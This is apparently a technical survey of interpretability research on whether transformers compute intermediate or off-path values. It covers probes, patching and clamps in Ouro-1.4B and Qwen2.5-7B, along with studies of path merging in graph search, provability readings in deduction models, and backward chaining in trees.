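The digit is hard to read because changing it barely changes the hidden state. In Ouro-1.4B, the spread among the ten versions of a question is only 5 to 7% of the spread between different questions. An ordinary probe takes one version at a time, so the differences between questions obscure the digit. Comparing minimal pairs removes those differences but requires several versions of the same question, so it can show that a digit is present but can't read the digit from a single new prompt.

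Probes can also detect irrelevant numbers. Shalev Merin added sentences such as "Unrelated fact: a nearby park has 43 benches" and varied the last digit of the number. In Ouro-1.4B, a probe identified this digit with 78 to 97% accuracy, although it was trained on numbers needed to solve the problem. When the text gave the benches a colour, another minimal-pair probe identified the colour almost perfectly. Yet changing the number of benches almost never changed the first token of the model's answer.

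Ordinary probes miss even a digit that is certainly present, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a value is absent. Success is also weak evidence that the model computed the value, because the probe may be detecting traces of the inputs.

The first warning applies mainly to questions with varied wording. For bare additions such as "What is 247 plus 580?", the ordinary probe reads the last digits of both numbers with 96 to 100% accuracy. The short equations with an unneeded variable, C, also have a fixed layout, but this doesn't guarantee that the probe will read them accurately. When Shalev Merin ran similar equations without C, the ordinary probe read the first digit of B's equation with only 59% accuracy at the last token of the prompt, while minimal pairs read it with 100%. Under the original study's 90% threshold, that digit would have counted as missing even though it was present.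 The study's low readings of C are therefore compatible with the model having calculated it.

### Is the sum more than a trace of its digits?

A linear probe can test whether the hidden state after "B = 4 + 3" contains the sum, 7. But the probe can predict the sum with some accuracy even if the state only holds the 4 and the 3 separately. To measure how accurate a probe can be without the sum, Shalev Merin gives the same kind of probe only the two digits. Its accuracy is the copy ceiling, and only a higher accuracy from the hidden state shows that the model has combined the digits.

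The probe predicts the remainder when the sum is divided by 5, so 7 counts as 2. This prevents a linear probe from getting the answer by adding the two digits itself. Among the 25 pairs of digits from 0 to 4, five have a sum with remainder 0 and five have a sum with remainder 1. Each group of five uses every first digit once and every second digit once. A probe that scores the digits separately therefore cannot get all ten pairs right, for the same reason that it could not handle plus and minus together.

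Combining two digits is not the same as adding them. A network can mix them in a generic way, for example by multiplying parts of their codes, and a probe may then be able to read the sum, the difference and many other functions. Shalev Merin therefore compares "B = 4 + 3" with "B = 4 − 3". A computed value should follow the operation, changing from 7 to 1, while a generic mixture need not. After removing everything that the separate digits explain, the test measures how much of the remaining variation in the hidden states the sum and the difference each explain:

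- D₊ is the sum's share minus the difference's share, on plus problems.
- D₋ is the difference's share minus the sum's share, on minus problems.
- I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2.

If the sum explains 1% and the difference 2% on both plus and minus problems, D₊ is −1 point, D₋ is +1 point, and I is 0, so a constant advantage for the difference cancels out. If the sum explains 3% and the difference 1% on plus problems, and the reverse on minus problems, I is 2 points. Both D₊ and D₋ must be positive to pass.

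Mixing can still raise I above zero, so the test needs a threshold that mixing alone does not reach. Shalev Merin built 420 sets of artificial states that contained copies and mixtures of the inputs, but no computed sum or difference. In these sets, I was at most 0.19 times the average share explained by the correct result. The threshold is 0.30 times that share, and none of 420 new sets passed it. In a later test with a different design, one of 270 sets passed that test's own threshold.

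An earlier version of the test compared probe accuracies instead of shares, and it failed at a token where Qwen2.5-7B was about to write B. Probes there could read the sum and the difference, but they could also read four random functions of the two digits with 99 to 100% accuracy, so high accuracy did not indicate which function the model had computed.

A clamp, which is a narrow form of patching, tests whether the model uses a value. If a second problem has "B = 4 + 1", so that B is 5, the clamp copies only the part of its state that represents B's value into the first problem's state. If the model then writes 5 instead of 7, it uses that part. The codes for B and for the copied digit (3 or 1) overlap, so Shalev Merin first removes the overlap to keep the patch from working by swapping the digits. The value counts as used if the clamp changes the output at least 10 percentage points more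 often than replacing a random part of the same size does. When applied one token before Qwen2.5-7B writes B, the clamp changed the written value in 61% of pairs, and the random replacement never did.

Ouro-1.4B is the only language model in the study in which a value the model never writes passed the test with plus and minus. In one problem, Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13, so the unwritten sum is 60 and the answer is 47. Such sums explained less than 1% of the remaining variation. The sum also equals the answer plus the number used (47 + 13), so a state that held the answer and a copy of the 13 would look the same. The clamp changed the digit Ouro wrote in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random replacement. This difference is too small to settle whether Ouro uses the sum.

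### Readable in one place and used in another

A model can compute a value that is readable at a token but has no effect there. Shalev Merin showed this with prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", which Qwen2.5-7B completes without naming the country. The test used 1,038 cities in 25 countries, and the model could identify each city's country and complete each prompt correctly.

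At the last token of the prompt, a simple readout identified the country with 92 to 100% accuracy from layer 12 on. But through layer 20, replacing the whole hidden state there with one from a prompt about a city in another country did not change the answer. At the city's own token, the clamp changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of pairs. The model therefore used the country information at the city's token rather than the copy at the last token.

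*Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) found a similar gap in small transformers that convert numbers to another base. Given 255, base 16 and digit position 1, for example, the model has to answer 15. The textbook method is to raise the base to the power of the position, divide the number by the result, round down, and take the remainder after dividing by the base. At the token for the digit position, linear probes explained 96 to 100% of the variation in the power and the unrounded quotient. Probes could already do much of this on the untrained model.

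Darade and Thorat tested what the output tokens took from the digit-position token by replacing what those tokens read there with material from another problem. The answer never changed when the other problem had a different number or base, but it switched in 99.8% of cases when the digit position was different. The output tokens therefore took only the digit position from this token, although a probe could also read the results of the power and the division from it.

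### Testing a needed value again

Shalev Merin re-tested the arithmetic task in Qwen2.5-7B with two-step problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 2; A = ?". The problems had no third equation to act as a distractor, so the re-test examined when the model works out B, which the answer needs, and not whether it skips the distractor.

When the model used a chain of thought, an ordinary probe read B with 64% accuracy before the chain began. The hidden states held combinations of the two digits beyond the copy ceiling. However, the comparison of plus and minus problems was inconclusive, because the states represented the difference more strongly than the sum in both.

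The shorter format, "B = 5, A = 6", does not repeat B's equation. In this format, replacing the whole state at the end of that equation changed the B that the model wrote in 96% of pairs, and so did replacing only the part that represented the copied digit. Replacing only the part that represented B, after removing the copied digit from it, changed the written B in just 2% of pairs. The model therefore took mainly the digit from that token. The tests could not settle whether it also held B before the chain.

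Without a chain, the model answered 69% of random problems of this kind correctly. Shalev Merin then asked whether the tokens after B's equation carry B to the answer. One of the tests used pairs of correctly answered problems like these:

- A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 2, so A = 6.
- A = 2 + B, B = 3 + 1, so A = 6.

Shalev Merin replaced the states of the five tokens between B's equation and the token just before the answer digit. At every layer, the first problem's states were swapped for those from the second. If these tokens carry B = 4, the model should add it to the first problem's 1 and answer 5, which is not the answer to either problem. The model gave the predicted answer in only 0.2% of 1,000 pairs that differed in B's second digit, and in 0.3% of 1,000 that differed in its first. When the states at the differing digit's own token were replaced instead, it did so in 88% and 90% of pairs.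 The answer therefore depends on the states at the digits' own tokens in the equation, and the later tokens do not carry B on its own.

The final token of B's equation, its second digit, might hold B. In pairs that differ only in the first digit, this token is the same in both problems, so any effect of replacing its state cannot come from swapping the digit written there. The replacement gave the predicted answer in about 6% of pairs, so the token holds B only weakly, if at all.

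Both problems in each of these pairs have the same answer, so the test could not show whether the later tokens carry a finished answer. Shalev Merin therefore repeated it with pairs such as "A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 2" and "A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 1", whose answers are 6 and 5. Replacing the five tokens' states produced the other problem's answer in about 8% of pairs, which is clearly above zero but below the 10% threshold set in advance, so the result is unresolved. A later analysis traced most of the effect to the "=" directly before the answer. Replacing the state of that token alone produced the other answer in 5 to 6% of pairs. That "=" is part of the line "A =" that the model is completing, so whether the model had an answer early depends partly on where we take the input to end.

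Evidence from another model also favours late calculation. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-8B on sums of three numbers. For nearly the first half of the layers, they kept the tokens from exchanging information about the particular numbers. They then let the last token read from the others for only two layers. The restricted model still correctly answered 99.5% of the sums that the full model had got right. Llama-3-8B can therefore add three numbers without first storing the sum of two of them at an earlier token, although it might normally do so.

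Larger models can hold such values between the question and the answer. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) placed meaningless filler there, such as a row of dots. On small systems of equations, the filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31 to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36%, although neither model wrote out any steps.

Brauer and colleagues then replaced what the model had stored at the dots with what it had stored for a problem with a different intermediate value. This changed the answer in 35% of 409 pairs, but to the predicted new answer in only 6.4%. The predicted answer also rose from 236th place to 15th in the model's ranking of candidate answers. Measuring this rank can therefore detect an influence too weak to change many answers, and could help settle the 8% result in Qwen.

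If Qwen2.5-7B does not carry B past its equation, it seems unlikely to carry a value like C, which the answer does not need. This is an inference from B, because the equation studies patched only values that the answer needed.

### Asking about the off-path value

Patching cannot show whether a model uses an off-path fact when the question is about something else. In "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5; A = ?", the answer should stay 6 even if patching changes the model's value for C.

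Whether a model uses a stored value can also depend on the question. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave language models short descriptions of several people, such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." A probe could read Alice's trait at Bob's tokens as well as at her own. The models relied on the information at Alice's tokens to answer "Is anyone tall?", but the information about Alice at Bob's tokens helped them answer "Who came after Alice?". A patch that has no effect on the answer to one question may therefore affect the answer to another.

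An experiment on C could exploit this by patching the model before a question that makes C matter. Because a question at the end cannot change the states before it, researchers could give the model one question at the start, let it read the equations, and then ask a different one:

1. Start the prompt with "Find A", followed by the equations for A, B and C in random order and a short neutral sentence.
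2. Run the model on the same prompt with "C = 4 + 3", and copy its states at the neutral sentence, at every layer, into the first run.
3. End the first prompt with "C = ?" and require an immediate answer. If the model answers 7 instead of 9, it has used something about C that it stored before it knew that C would matter.
4. Do the same for B, changing its equation to "B = 2 + 1" and asking for B at the end.
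5. As a check, patch C but ask for A at the end. The answer should stay 6.

If patching changed the answer from 9 to 7, that would not prove that the model had calculated C, because the states at the neutral sentence might contain only a copy of the changed digit. Clamping C's value while removing the copied digits could distinguish calculation from copying. Replacing the states at the changed digit itself should alter the answer in either case, which would confirm that patching works in this setting.

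| Does patching B change the answer about B? | Does patching C change the answer about C? | What would fit, if the clamp rules out copies |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | the model calculates both values in advance, needed or not |
| yes | no | it calculates in advance only what the first question needs |
| no | no | it calculates a value only when asked for it, or stores values that it does not use |
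| no | yes | a flaw in the experiment is more likely than a model that prepares only C |

If neither patch has an effect, minimal pairs could show whether the neutral sentence contains the values anyway, like the idle copy of the country in the capitals test. Without "Find A", nothing in the prompt would mark C as irrelevant, so a positive result would show only that the model prepares for any question.

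The closest published experiment is of this second kind. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on programs of 17 lines. Each line except the last sets a variable equal to a digit or to an earlier variable, and the last line is a query for the value of one variable. For example, a program might contain "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q" among unrelated lines, and end with a query for z. The trained model answered more than 99.9% of new programs correctly.

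They then ran a copy of each program with a different starting digit and patched states from it into the original run. When they replaced the state at the b in "q = b", the answer often changed to the new digit, so the line for q held q's value before the model reached the question. The effect was weaker at later steps in longer chains, and the model often took a shortcut when the digit was on the first line.

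The patching experiment covered only the chain that the question asked about, but the causal mask extends the result to other questions. If the last line had asked for an unrelated variable, "q = 8" would have been an off-path fact, but the states before the question would have been the same. The model must therefore derive some off-path facts in advance. The paper suggests that the model tracks only what it needs to follow the references, not the complete state of the program, but the question cannot affect what the model tracks on earlier lines because it comes last.

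These facts require substitution but no calculation. Any variable in the program could be the one asked about, and the model did not get a question at the start that it could have used to work out which chains to ignore.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, the study of boxes and their changing contents, suggests by contrast that pretrained language models do not work out a box's new contents as they read each change. Its probes could not read the updated contents of the affected boxes from the last token or from the sentences describing each change. But a failed probe is weak evidence of absence, and the study did not patch the states for one box before asking about it. Apparently nobody has yet run the experiment with the question at the start and an off-path value that the model would have to calculate.

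## Computing from every starting point at once

The best evidence that transformers work out more than a question needs comes from small models trained from scratch on deduction. Some search graphs, and others decide what follows from if-then rules. In both cases, researchers found computation that seems to cover the whole problem at once, but they mostly checked it on the path to the answer or averaged their measurements over everything in the problem. We therefore have to partly infer whether it extends to facts off that path.

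### Choosing the next step in a graph

Saparov and colleagues gave transformers a list of arrows between numbered nodes, along with a start node and a goal node. The arrows never form a loop, and some path always leads from the start to the goal. The model has to name the next node on that path.

This is equivalent to finding a proof with one-premise rules. In an example from the paper, Alice is a mammal, and the goal is to prove that she can shiver. Mammals are warm-blooded, and warm-blooded animals can shiver. Mammals also have fur, and animals with fur shed. Birds are warm-blooded too. The correct next step is "Alice is warm-blooded". "Alice has fur" and "Alice sheds" are off-path facts, and "Alice is a bird" is a dead end.

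A model has to look ahead to choose "warm-blooded" over "has fur". Saparov and colleagues call the distance it has to look the lookahead, which is the length of the correct path or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter. In the example it is 2. Most randomly generated graphs have a lookahead of 1 or 2, so a model trained on them gets little practice at searching further.

The researchers therefore designed "balanced" graphs, in which all lookaheads are equally common. Each graph begins as a chain from the start to the goal. The generator adds other chains from the start, each as long as the correct one or one arrow longer, and then adds more nodes and arrows. These additions prevent simple cues, such as the number of arrows at a node, from revealing the answer. The graphs contain many off-path facts, many of them as far from the start as the necessary ones.

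The main model has six layers and no causal mask. After training on 883 million balanced graphs with up to 41 nodes, it solved new problems almost perfectly at every lookahead up to 20. A model trained on ordinary random graphs did badly even at a lookahead of 5, although its training data included some examples of that length.

### Merging paths

Six layers cannot cover 20 steps at one step per layer. Saparov and colleagues propose that the model instead keeps a set of reachable nodes for each node and merges these sets from layer to layer, a method they call path merging.

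Suppose a graph has two branches, 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 and 1 → 6 → 7 → 8 → 9, with 1 as the start and 5 as the goal. Suppose also that each node has a set of nodes and, in each layer, adds to that set the sets of all the nodes already in it.

| Node | Set at first | After one merge | After two merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 6 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 |
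| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 7 | 7, 8 | 7, 8, 9 |
| 7 | 8 | 8, 9 | 8, 9 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

After two merges, the set for 2 contains the goal and the set for 6 does not, so the next node is 2. Each merge doubles how far ahead the sets reach, from one arrow at first to two and then four. Five merges would reach 32 arrows ahead, more than the hardest test problems require.

Computing the rows for nodes 6, 7 and 8 is off-path computation, because the model doesn't need them to find that 2 leads to 5. If the graph is read as a logic problem with 1 as a given fact, the set for node 1 lists everything the premises establish, including the off-path facts 6 to 9. The other sets are conditional. For example, the set for node 7 shows that 8 and 9 would follow from 7, whether or not anything establishes 7.

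### What the tracing could detect

Saparov and colleagues tested their proposal with interventions instead of probes. They altered the model's attention, which carries information between tokens, one connection at a time:

1. They ran the model on a problem and recorded how strongly each token attended to every other token in each layer.
2. In the last layer, they cut each connection to the final token, or made it as strong as the strongest one. They kept the connections whose change made the model less confident in its answer.
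3. In earlier layers, they made the same changes and kept a connection if it affected the answer or one of the connections kept in the last layer.
4. They changed the node numbers in the prompt, one node at a time, to find out which nodes each kept connection depended on.
5. They linked the kept connections from the first layer to the output and discarded any that did not lead there.

A problem counted as explained if, for every node on the path from start to goal, an unbroken series of merges carried information from that node's token in the first layer to the final token in the last layer. Path merging explained almost all of the trained models' answers on 2,000 new problems, 100 for each lookahead. The same procedure did not find path merging in an untrained model.

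This is strong evidence that the model merges sets along the path to the goal. But the procedure was bound to miss most off-path computation. If the model also merged the sets for 6 and 7 but its answer did not depend on those merges, the researchers would have discarded them in step 5. Their criterion for an explained problem also covers only nodes on the path. Saparov and colleagues present the search from every node as a finding in their abstract, but call it a hypothesis when they describe the algorithm.

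There is another reason to believe the hypothesis, at least for the early layers, which the paper does not mention. Suppose the path to the goal has 16 arrows, so its middle node is eight arrows from both the start and the goal. To solve the problem in six layers, the model has to start merging sets around this node in the first layers, when those sets reach only two or four arrows. At that stage, the node's state cannot reflect whether it lies between the start and the goal. The middle of an equally long wrong branch looks much the same, and the same weights process both. The model must therefore also be merging sets on the wrong branch, unless some cue distinguishes the two, which the balanced graphs were designed to prevent.

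The model has no causal mask, so every token can attend to the query from the first layer. But the model cannot pick out the relevant nodes that early, because finding them requires a long search. In later layers it could stop extending sets that turn out to be irrelevant, but the tracing does not show whether it does. Probing the tokens of off-path nodes could settle this, for example by testing whether the state of node 6 contains information about node 9 after the final merge.

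The trained model also merges less efficiently than the table suggests. Saparov and colleagues call a merge maximal if it joins the largest sets available at that layer, and a notable share of the merges were not maximal. They explain that the model has more layers than it needs, so training does not push it to double its reach at each layer. This may also be why a model trained on lookaheads up to 12 worked on 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

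Path merging was hard to learn on larger graphs. For eight-layer models, the share of training runs that learned the task fell almost to zero as the maximum graph size increased. Larger models were no more reliable, and models designed more like current language models had the same difficulty. Models that could write out their search needed only three or four layers but still struggled with larger graphs. These results show that small transformers can learn to search this way with suitable training data, but not that large language models do so.

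### Reading provability across a whole problem

A set of reachable nodes is not enough when rules have several premises, because a conclusion then depends on facts from several branches. Vompa and Tammet studied this more general kind of deduction and looked for signs that the model had established each proposition, rather than for reachability.

Their smallest main model has eight layers and about two million parameters. They trained it on randomly generated problems with up to 30 propositions and depths up to 6. Depth is the number of rounds of forward chaining needed to reach a provable query or, if the query is unprovable, the number of rounds until nothing new follows. They tested the model mainly on problems from another generator, which arranges propositions in levels and then adds distracting rules.

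More layers greatly improved the answers that models gave without writing out any steps:

| Layers | Answering directly, depth up to 6 | With a chain of thought, depth up to 6 | Answering directly, depth 7 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7% | 97.4% | 62.7% |
| 16 | 96.6% | 98.7% | 60.3% |
| 32 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 72.0% |
| 128 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 93.2% |

To find out how the deeper models did this, Vompa and Tammet reused the step that produces the model's answer. At the end of a problem, the model compares its last hidden state with two vectors, one for "provable" and one for "unprovable". Vompa and Tammet made the same comparison at every token of the problem and after every layer. Layers can encode the same information in different directions, so they first rotated each earlier layer's hidden states to match the last layer's as closely as possible. This rotation, called Procrustes alignment,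 leaves all distances and angles between the states unchanged.

Vompa and Tammet then checked the readings against a logic solver that determined whether each proposition was provable. For problems within the training depth, the readings became more accurate across the whole problem statement as the number of layers rose from 8 to 128. They interpret this as a trace of forward chaining, in which the model records each proposition it has established at that proposition's tokens.

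This kind of probe avoids two weaknesses of the earlier studies. It adds no names to the prompt that might trigger the computation. It also has no classifier trained to predict provability, so it has little opportunity to learn deduction itself. If a token for E reads as "provable", its state resembles the one the model uses to answer that a query is provable. However, the researchers did not patch these states, so the readings do not show whether the model uses the states to reach its answer.

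### Two speeds in the same model

Vompa and Tammet also followed the reading for the query itself through the layers of the eight-layer model, using one set of problems in which every rule had one premise and another in which every rule had three.

With one-premise rules, the model settled on the correct answer in most problems after about log₂(depth) layers, rounded up. With three-premise rules, it took about as many layers as the problem had steps. For problems of depth 6, that is three layers compared with six. We would expect this if the model joins rules when they have one premise and derives facts step by step when they have three. The results also agree with Merrill and Sabharwal's theoretical argument that shortcuts of logarithmic depth suit one-premise rules but not rules with several premises.

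Accuracy shows a similar contrast. These are the results for problems of depth 5, from models whose hidden states contain 256 numbers:

| Layers | One premise per rule | Three premises per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 60% |
| 4 | 92% | 65% |
| 8 | 98% | 90% |

Four layers are too few to derive five facts one layer at a time, and four-layer models did poorly on three-premise problems. Widening their hidden states from 128 to 512 numbers raised accuracy on these problems from 63% to 72%, but widening did not significantly improve the eight-layer models. Vompa and Tammet suggest that models with too few layers have to join rules together instead, which requires holding more information at once.

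But early settling does not always mean that a model has joined rules. Even two-layer models solved 84% of the one-premise problems of depth 5, where random guessing would give 50%. Two rounds of doubling cover only four steps, so unless these models extend chains faster than that, some of their success probably comes from statistical cues. They scored only 60% on the three-premise problems, so cues seem to help less there. The difference in speed could then partly reflect how much the cues help, rather than how the models reason.

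A related experiment gives this explanation some support. Vompa and Tammet trained a model that applies a single layer for eight rounds. On depth-6 problems from the training generator, its answers settled in fewer than six rounds, which they attribute to shortcuts. On the problems arranged in levels, its answers took at least as many rounds as there were steps.

### Why established intermediate facts matter

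The readings of provability do not fit a model that only joins rules. Such a model would establish C without establishing B, so the tokens for B should not read as "provable". In the deeper models, however, the tokens for intermediate propositions such as B increasingly did read as "provable".

Vompa and Tammet regard this as an open puzzle. The timing on one-premise problems suggests rule synthesis, but the intermediate facts suggest forward chaining. Forward chaining also needs only six layers for six steps, yet on the problems arranged in levels, direct answers did not reliably come within one percentage point of chain of thought until the model had 48 layers. They conclude that the model may use something between the two methods.

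The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different tests. The timing was measured in an eight-layer model on problems with a fixed number of premises, while the rising readings come from models with up to 128 layers on problems with mixed rules. A shallow model might join rules where it can, while a deep one has enough layers to establish facts one at a time.

A model could also join rules and then apply every rule, old and new, to the given facts. It would reach C quickly and still mark B as true, along with E and F on the other branch. The readings are therefore evidence against pure rule synthesis, but not against this mixture, which is as exhaustive as forward chaining.

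### Whether the readings include off-path facts

Vompa and Tammet report the accuracy of their readings for all tokens and by the number of propositions in a problem, but not separately for necessary and off-path propositions. The overall accuracy also includes facts stated in the problem, which a model can mark as provable without deduction. An improvement in overall accuracy could come from any of these groups.

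The score they use, called F1, makes this harder to judge. It combines precision, the share of "provable" readings that are correct, with recall, the share of provable tokens that the probe finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a problem has 20 provable propositions with one token each, and only five of them are necessary. A model that marked just those five would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 25%, so its F1 would be 0.40. A score close to 1 would therefore require the model to mark off-path facts as well. But if half of all tokens are provable, a probe that always outputs "provable" scores 0.67 whatever its input. A middling score could therefore come from a model that derives off-path facts or from a probe that is mostly guessing.

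The problems with unprovable queries, which make up half of the test problems, would be more informative. Since these queries have no proof, no proposition in the problems is necessary, but some can still be provable. If the model marks those too, it derives facts that no proof of the query uses. A goal-directed search could also derive some of these facts, but not those from which no chain of rules leads to the query.

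Researchers could check this without training a new model. The solver already determines which propositions are provable, and a similar program could sort them into stated facts, necessary facts and off-path facts, which don't lead to the query. Comparing the readings for necessary and off-path facts that take the same number of steps to derive would show whether relevance makes a difference.

### What the written traces teach

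If the models mark off-path facts, their training may be the reason. Vompa and Tammet trained each model both to answer a problem directly and to write a chain of thought for it. Neither output can use the other, but both are computed from the same hidden states over the problem statement.

The chains of thought in the training data come from forward chaining. At each step, the solver scans the rules from left to right and applies the first one that yields a new fact. It uses the query only to decide when to stop, which it does when it derives the query or when nothing more follows. For example, if A is a fact, the query is C, and the rules are, in order, A implies E, E implies F, A implies B, and B implies C, the solver derives E, F, B and C. The model therefore learns to write E and F, which the proof does not need, before it gets to B. If the query has no proof, the chain of thought lists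 everything that can be derived.

Training on these traces rewards the model for detecting any rule whose premises hold, even if the query doesn't need its conclusion. To answer directly, the model then has to carry out many such steps within its layers. It would plausibly reuse what it learned from the traces and establish E and F as well as B. Puduppully and colleagues saw something similar when they repeated the grade-school math experiment of Ye and colleagues with training solutions that computed every quantity. Their model wrote out most of the unnecessary quantities.

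The traces were also essential to the models' success. These are the accuracies for direct answers on problems arranged in levels, with a depth of up to 6:

| Layers | Trained with traces | Trained without traces |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7% | 65.6% |
| 16 | 96.6% | 53.9% |
| 32 | 99.6% | 61.6% |

Without traces, the deeper models did no better than the eight-layer one, and none of the three was reliable. The study therefore cannot tell us whether a model that successfully learned deduction from answers alone would also derive everything. Training on traces that contain only the necessary steps would be a useful comparison. If off-path facts were still readable, the original traces could not be the only cause of exhaustive derivation. If they became unreadable while accuracy stayed high, that would suggest the model had learned exhaustive derivation from the solver's traces.

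General-purpose language models may not do this kind of silent deduction. Vompa and Tammet tested open models with about 30 billion parameters on the same problems. When the models had to answer immediately, their accuracy on the problems arranged in levels fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, at depths of 2 or more. Qwen 3, the best of them, was right more than 90% of the time when it could write out its reasoning.

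### When training finds the exhaustive method

Recent theory distinguishes what a transformer could compute with suitable weights from what it learns in training. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) consider a model that has to report, for every pair of nodes in an undirected graph, whether a path connects them. (This is not the Ye of the grade-school math study.)

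They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can do this if no two connected nodes are more than 3ᴸ links apart. In each layer, attention multiplies three copies of what the previous layer stored, so a reach of d links becomes 3d. They also prove that no such model with non-negative weights can always succeed beyond this distance. The models they trained matched the theory. Two-layer models were reliable up to 9 links, and three-layer models up to 27.

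Models with enough layers did not always learn the method. Ordinary two-layer transformers trained on random graphs with 20 nodes did almost perfectly on new random graphs. But when the graph consisted of two separate chains of ten nodes, they almost never got every pair right, even though no two connected nodes were more than 9 links apart.

Ye, Fu and colleagues trace this failure to training graphs in which some connected nodes were too far apart for the model to tell that they were connected. The model could reduce its errors on those graphs only with a shortcut, such as guessing that two nodes with many links are connected. When the researchers removed these graphs from the training data, the models learned the general method and could also handle the two chains. Including a small share of such graphs in the training data did no harm.

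The study of path merging similarly needed balanced graphs. In both cases, training led to the exhaustive method only when the data discouraged shortcuts. But this task asks about every pair, so no pair is off-path. The result shows that training can produce a computation over all pairs when all of them are needed. It does not show whether a model would do the same for a single query.

The experiments by Merrill and Sabharwal have the same limitation. They trained transformers on sequences of permutations (rearrangements of five items) to output, at every position, the combined effect of all the permutations so far. A model needed about 4.8 more layers to handle sequences twice as long, whereas doubling its width extended the length by only about seven permutations. Trained models can therefore combine long chains with depth that grows logarithmically with length, but these models had to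 output every intermediate result.

In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) consider a task with a single goal. Their model writes out a depth-first search, which follows one branch until it reaches the goal or has to turn back. Before each move, a model with k layers checks which of the next nodes can lead to the goal within 1 + 2^(k−3) arrows, counted from the current node. This distance is 2 arrows with three layers, 9 with six, and 129 with ten.

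This look-ahead is exhaustive by design. Each added layer doubles the range stored for every arrow in the prompt, including arrows far from the current node. The goal does not affect the stored ranges, and only the last layer checks whether they contain it. Ma and Sojoudi set these weights by hand, so they prove that a transformer can look ahead exhaustively, but not that it would learn to. Their proof that training can find the right weights covers only a two-layer model that searches without this look-ahead, learns from written traces, and has its first layer fixed in advance.

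Models can also learn to find paths without merging sets. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports nearly perfect accuracy on grids but poor generalisation on graphs made of separate chains. It suggests that this is because a model can represent each node of a grid by a few coordinates that make connections easy to determine, while separate chains have no such simple layout. For example, if every arrow in a grid points right or up, comparing the positions of two nodes shows whether a path leads from one to the other.

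In *Spectral Journey* (2025), a transformer trained to predict shortest paths relied on distances between its representations of edges instead of extending paths layer by layer. A probe that looks for growing sets of reachable nodes could miss such a method. The model might still be exhaustive, because assigning a position to every edge also covers parts of the graph that the query does not involve.

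## Working backwards from the question

Path merging can cover a whole graph before it uses the query, but some small transformers start from the query and search backwards. The clearest example is a model that finds paths through trees. It searches from the goal but also computes pieces of paths that the answer may not use.

### Climbing from the goal, one layer at a time

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a model on random trees with 16 nodes, each with at most two outgoing arrows. The prompt lists the tree's 15 arrows, then names a goal and the root. The goal is always a leaf, a node with no outgoing arrows. The model has to write the path from the root to the goal. It has six layers, one attention head per layer and a causal mask. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

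One of the paper's examples has two branches:

- 9 → 1 → 5 → 13 → 15 → 0 → 6 → 12 → 10 → 11
- 9 → 7 → 8 → 14 → 4 → 3 → 2

The goal is 11. Suppose the model has already written the path as far as 15 and needs the next node. In layer 1, the token for each arrow's second node takes in the first node, so the token for 11 now holds the whole arrow "10 → 11". The last token of the text also takes in the goal. In each later layer, the last token finds the arrow that leads to the node it found most recently, and copies the node where that arrow starts:

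| Layer | Arrow found | Node added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 11 (the goal) |
| 2 | 10 → 11 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 → 10 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 → 12 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 → 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 15 → 0 | 15 |

The climb reaches 15 through 0, so the next node is 0. This is backward chaining, and it never visits the branch that leads to 2. A climb like this would also fit the results on grade-school math problems, where whether a quantity was necessary could be read from earlier layers if the quantity was closer to the query.

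To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues swapped the outputs of attention heads between trees. If the account is right, the head in layer 3 passes on only the node two arrows above the goal, which is 12 here. Its output should then be interchangeable with its output for any other tree that has 12 two arrows above the goal, however different the rest of that tree is. They measured the cost of a swap by the model's loss, which is its prediction error:

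share of performance kept = (loss after the swap − loss from guessing) / (normal loss − loss from guessing)

The share is 1 if the swap does no harm and 0 if it reduces the model to guessing. For paths of up to five arrows, the share was close to 1 for every head. On longer paths it stayed high for the first four layers, but swapping the outputs of the last two layers made the model confidently wrong.

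This is stronger evidence than a probe could give, because it shows what the answer depends on. It does not show whether the heads also write information about other branches that the model does not use, because swapping that information would not affect the answer either.

Trees also make backward chaining unusually easy. Only one arrow leads to each node, so a search backwards from the goal has only one route and no dead ends, while a search forwards from the root can go wrong at every fork. In logic problems, several rules can have the same conclusion, so a backward search can branch too. A model that works backwards in trees might not do so in logic problems.

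### Subgoals chosen before the goal is known

With six layers, the model can climb only five arrows up from the goal. At the root of the example tree, it has to choose between 1 and 7, and 1 is eight arrows above the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues found that the model also uses other tokens to climb from other nodes at the same time. These tokens are commas, or node names that the model has already copied elsewhere, so it can use them as working memory. The researchers call them register tokens, and call the nodes where these extra climbs start subgoals.

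In the example, the last token could climb from 11 to 6 by layer 4. Meanwhile, one register token could climb from 6 to 13 and another from 13 to 9. The last token could then join the three pieces in the remaining two layers and find that 1 leads to the goal.

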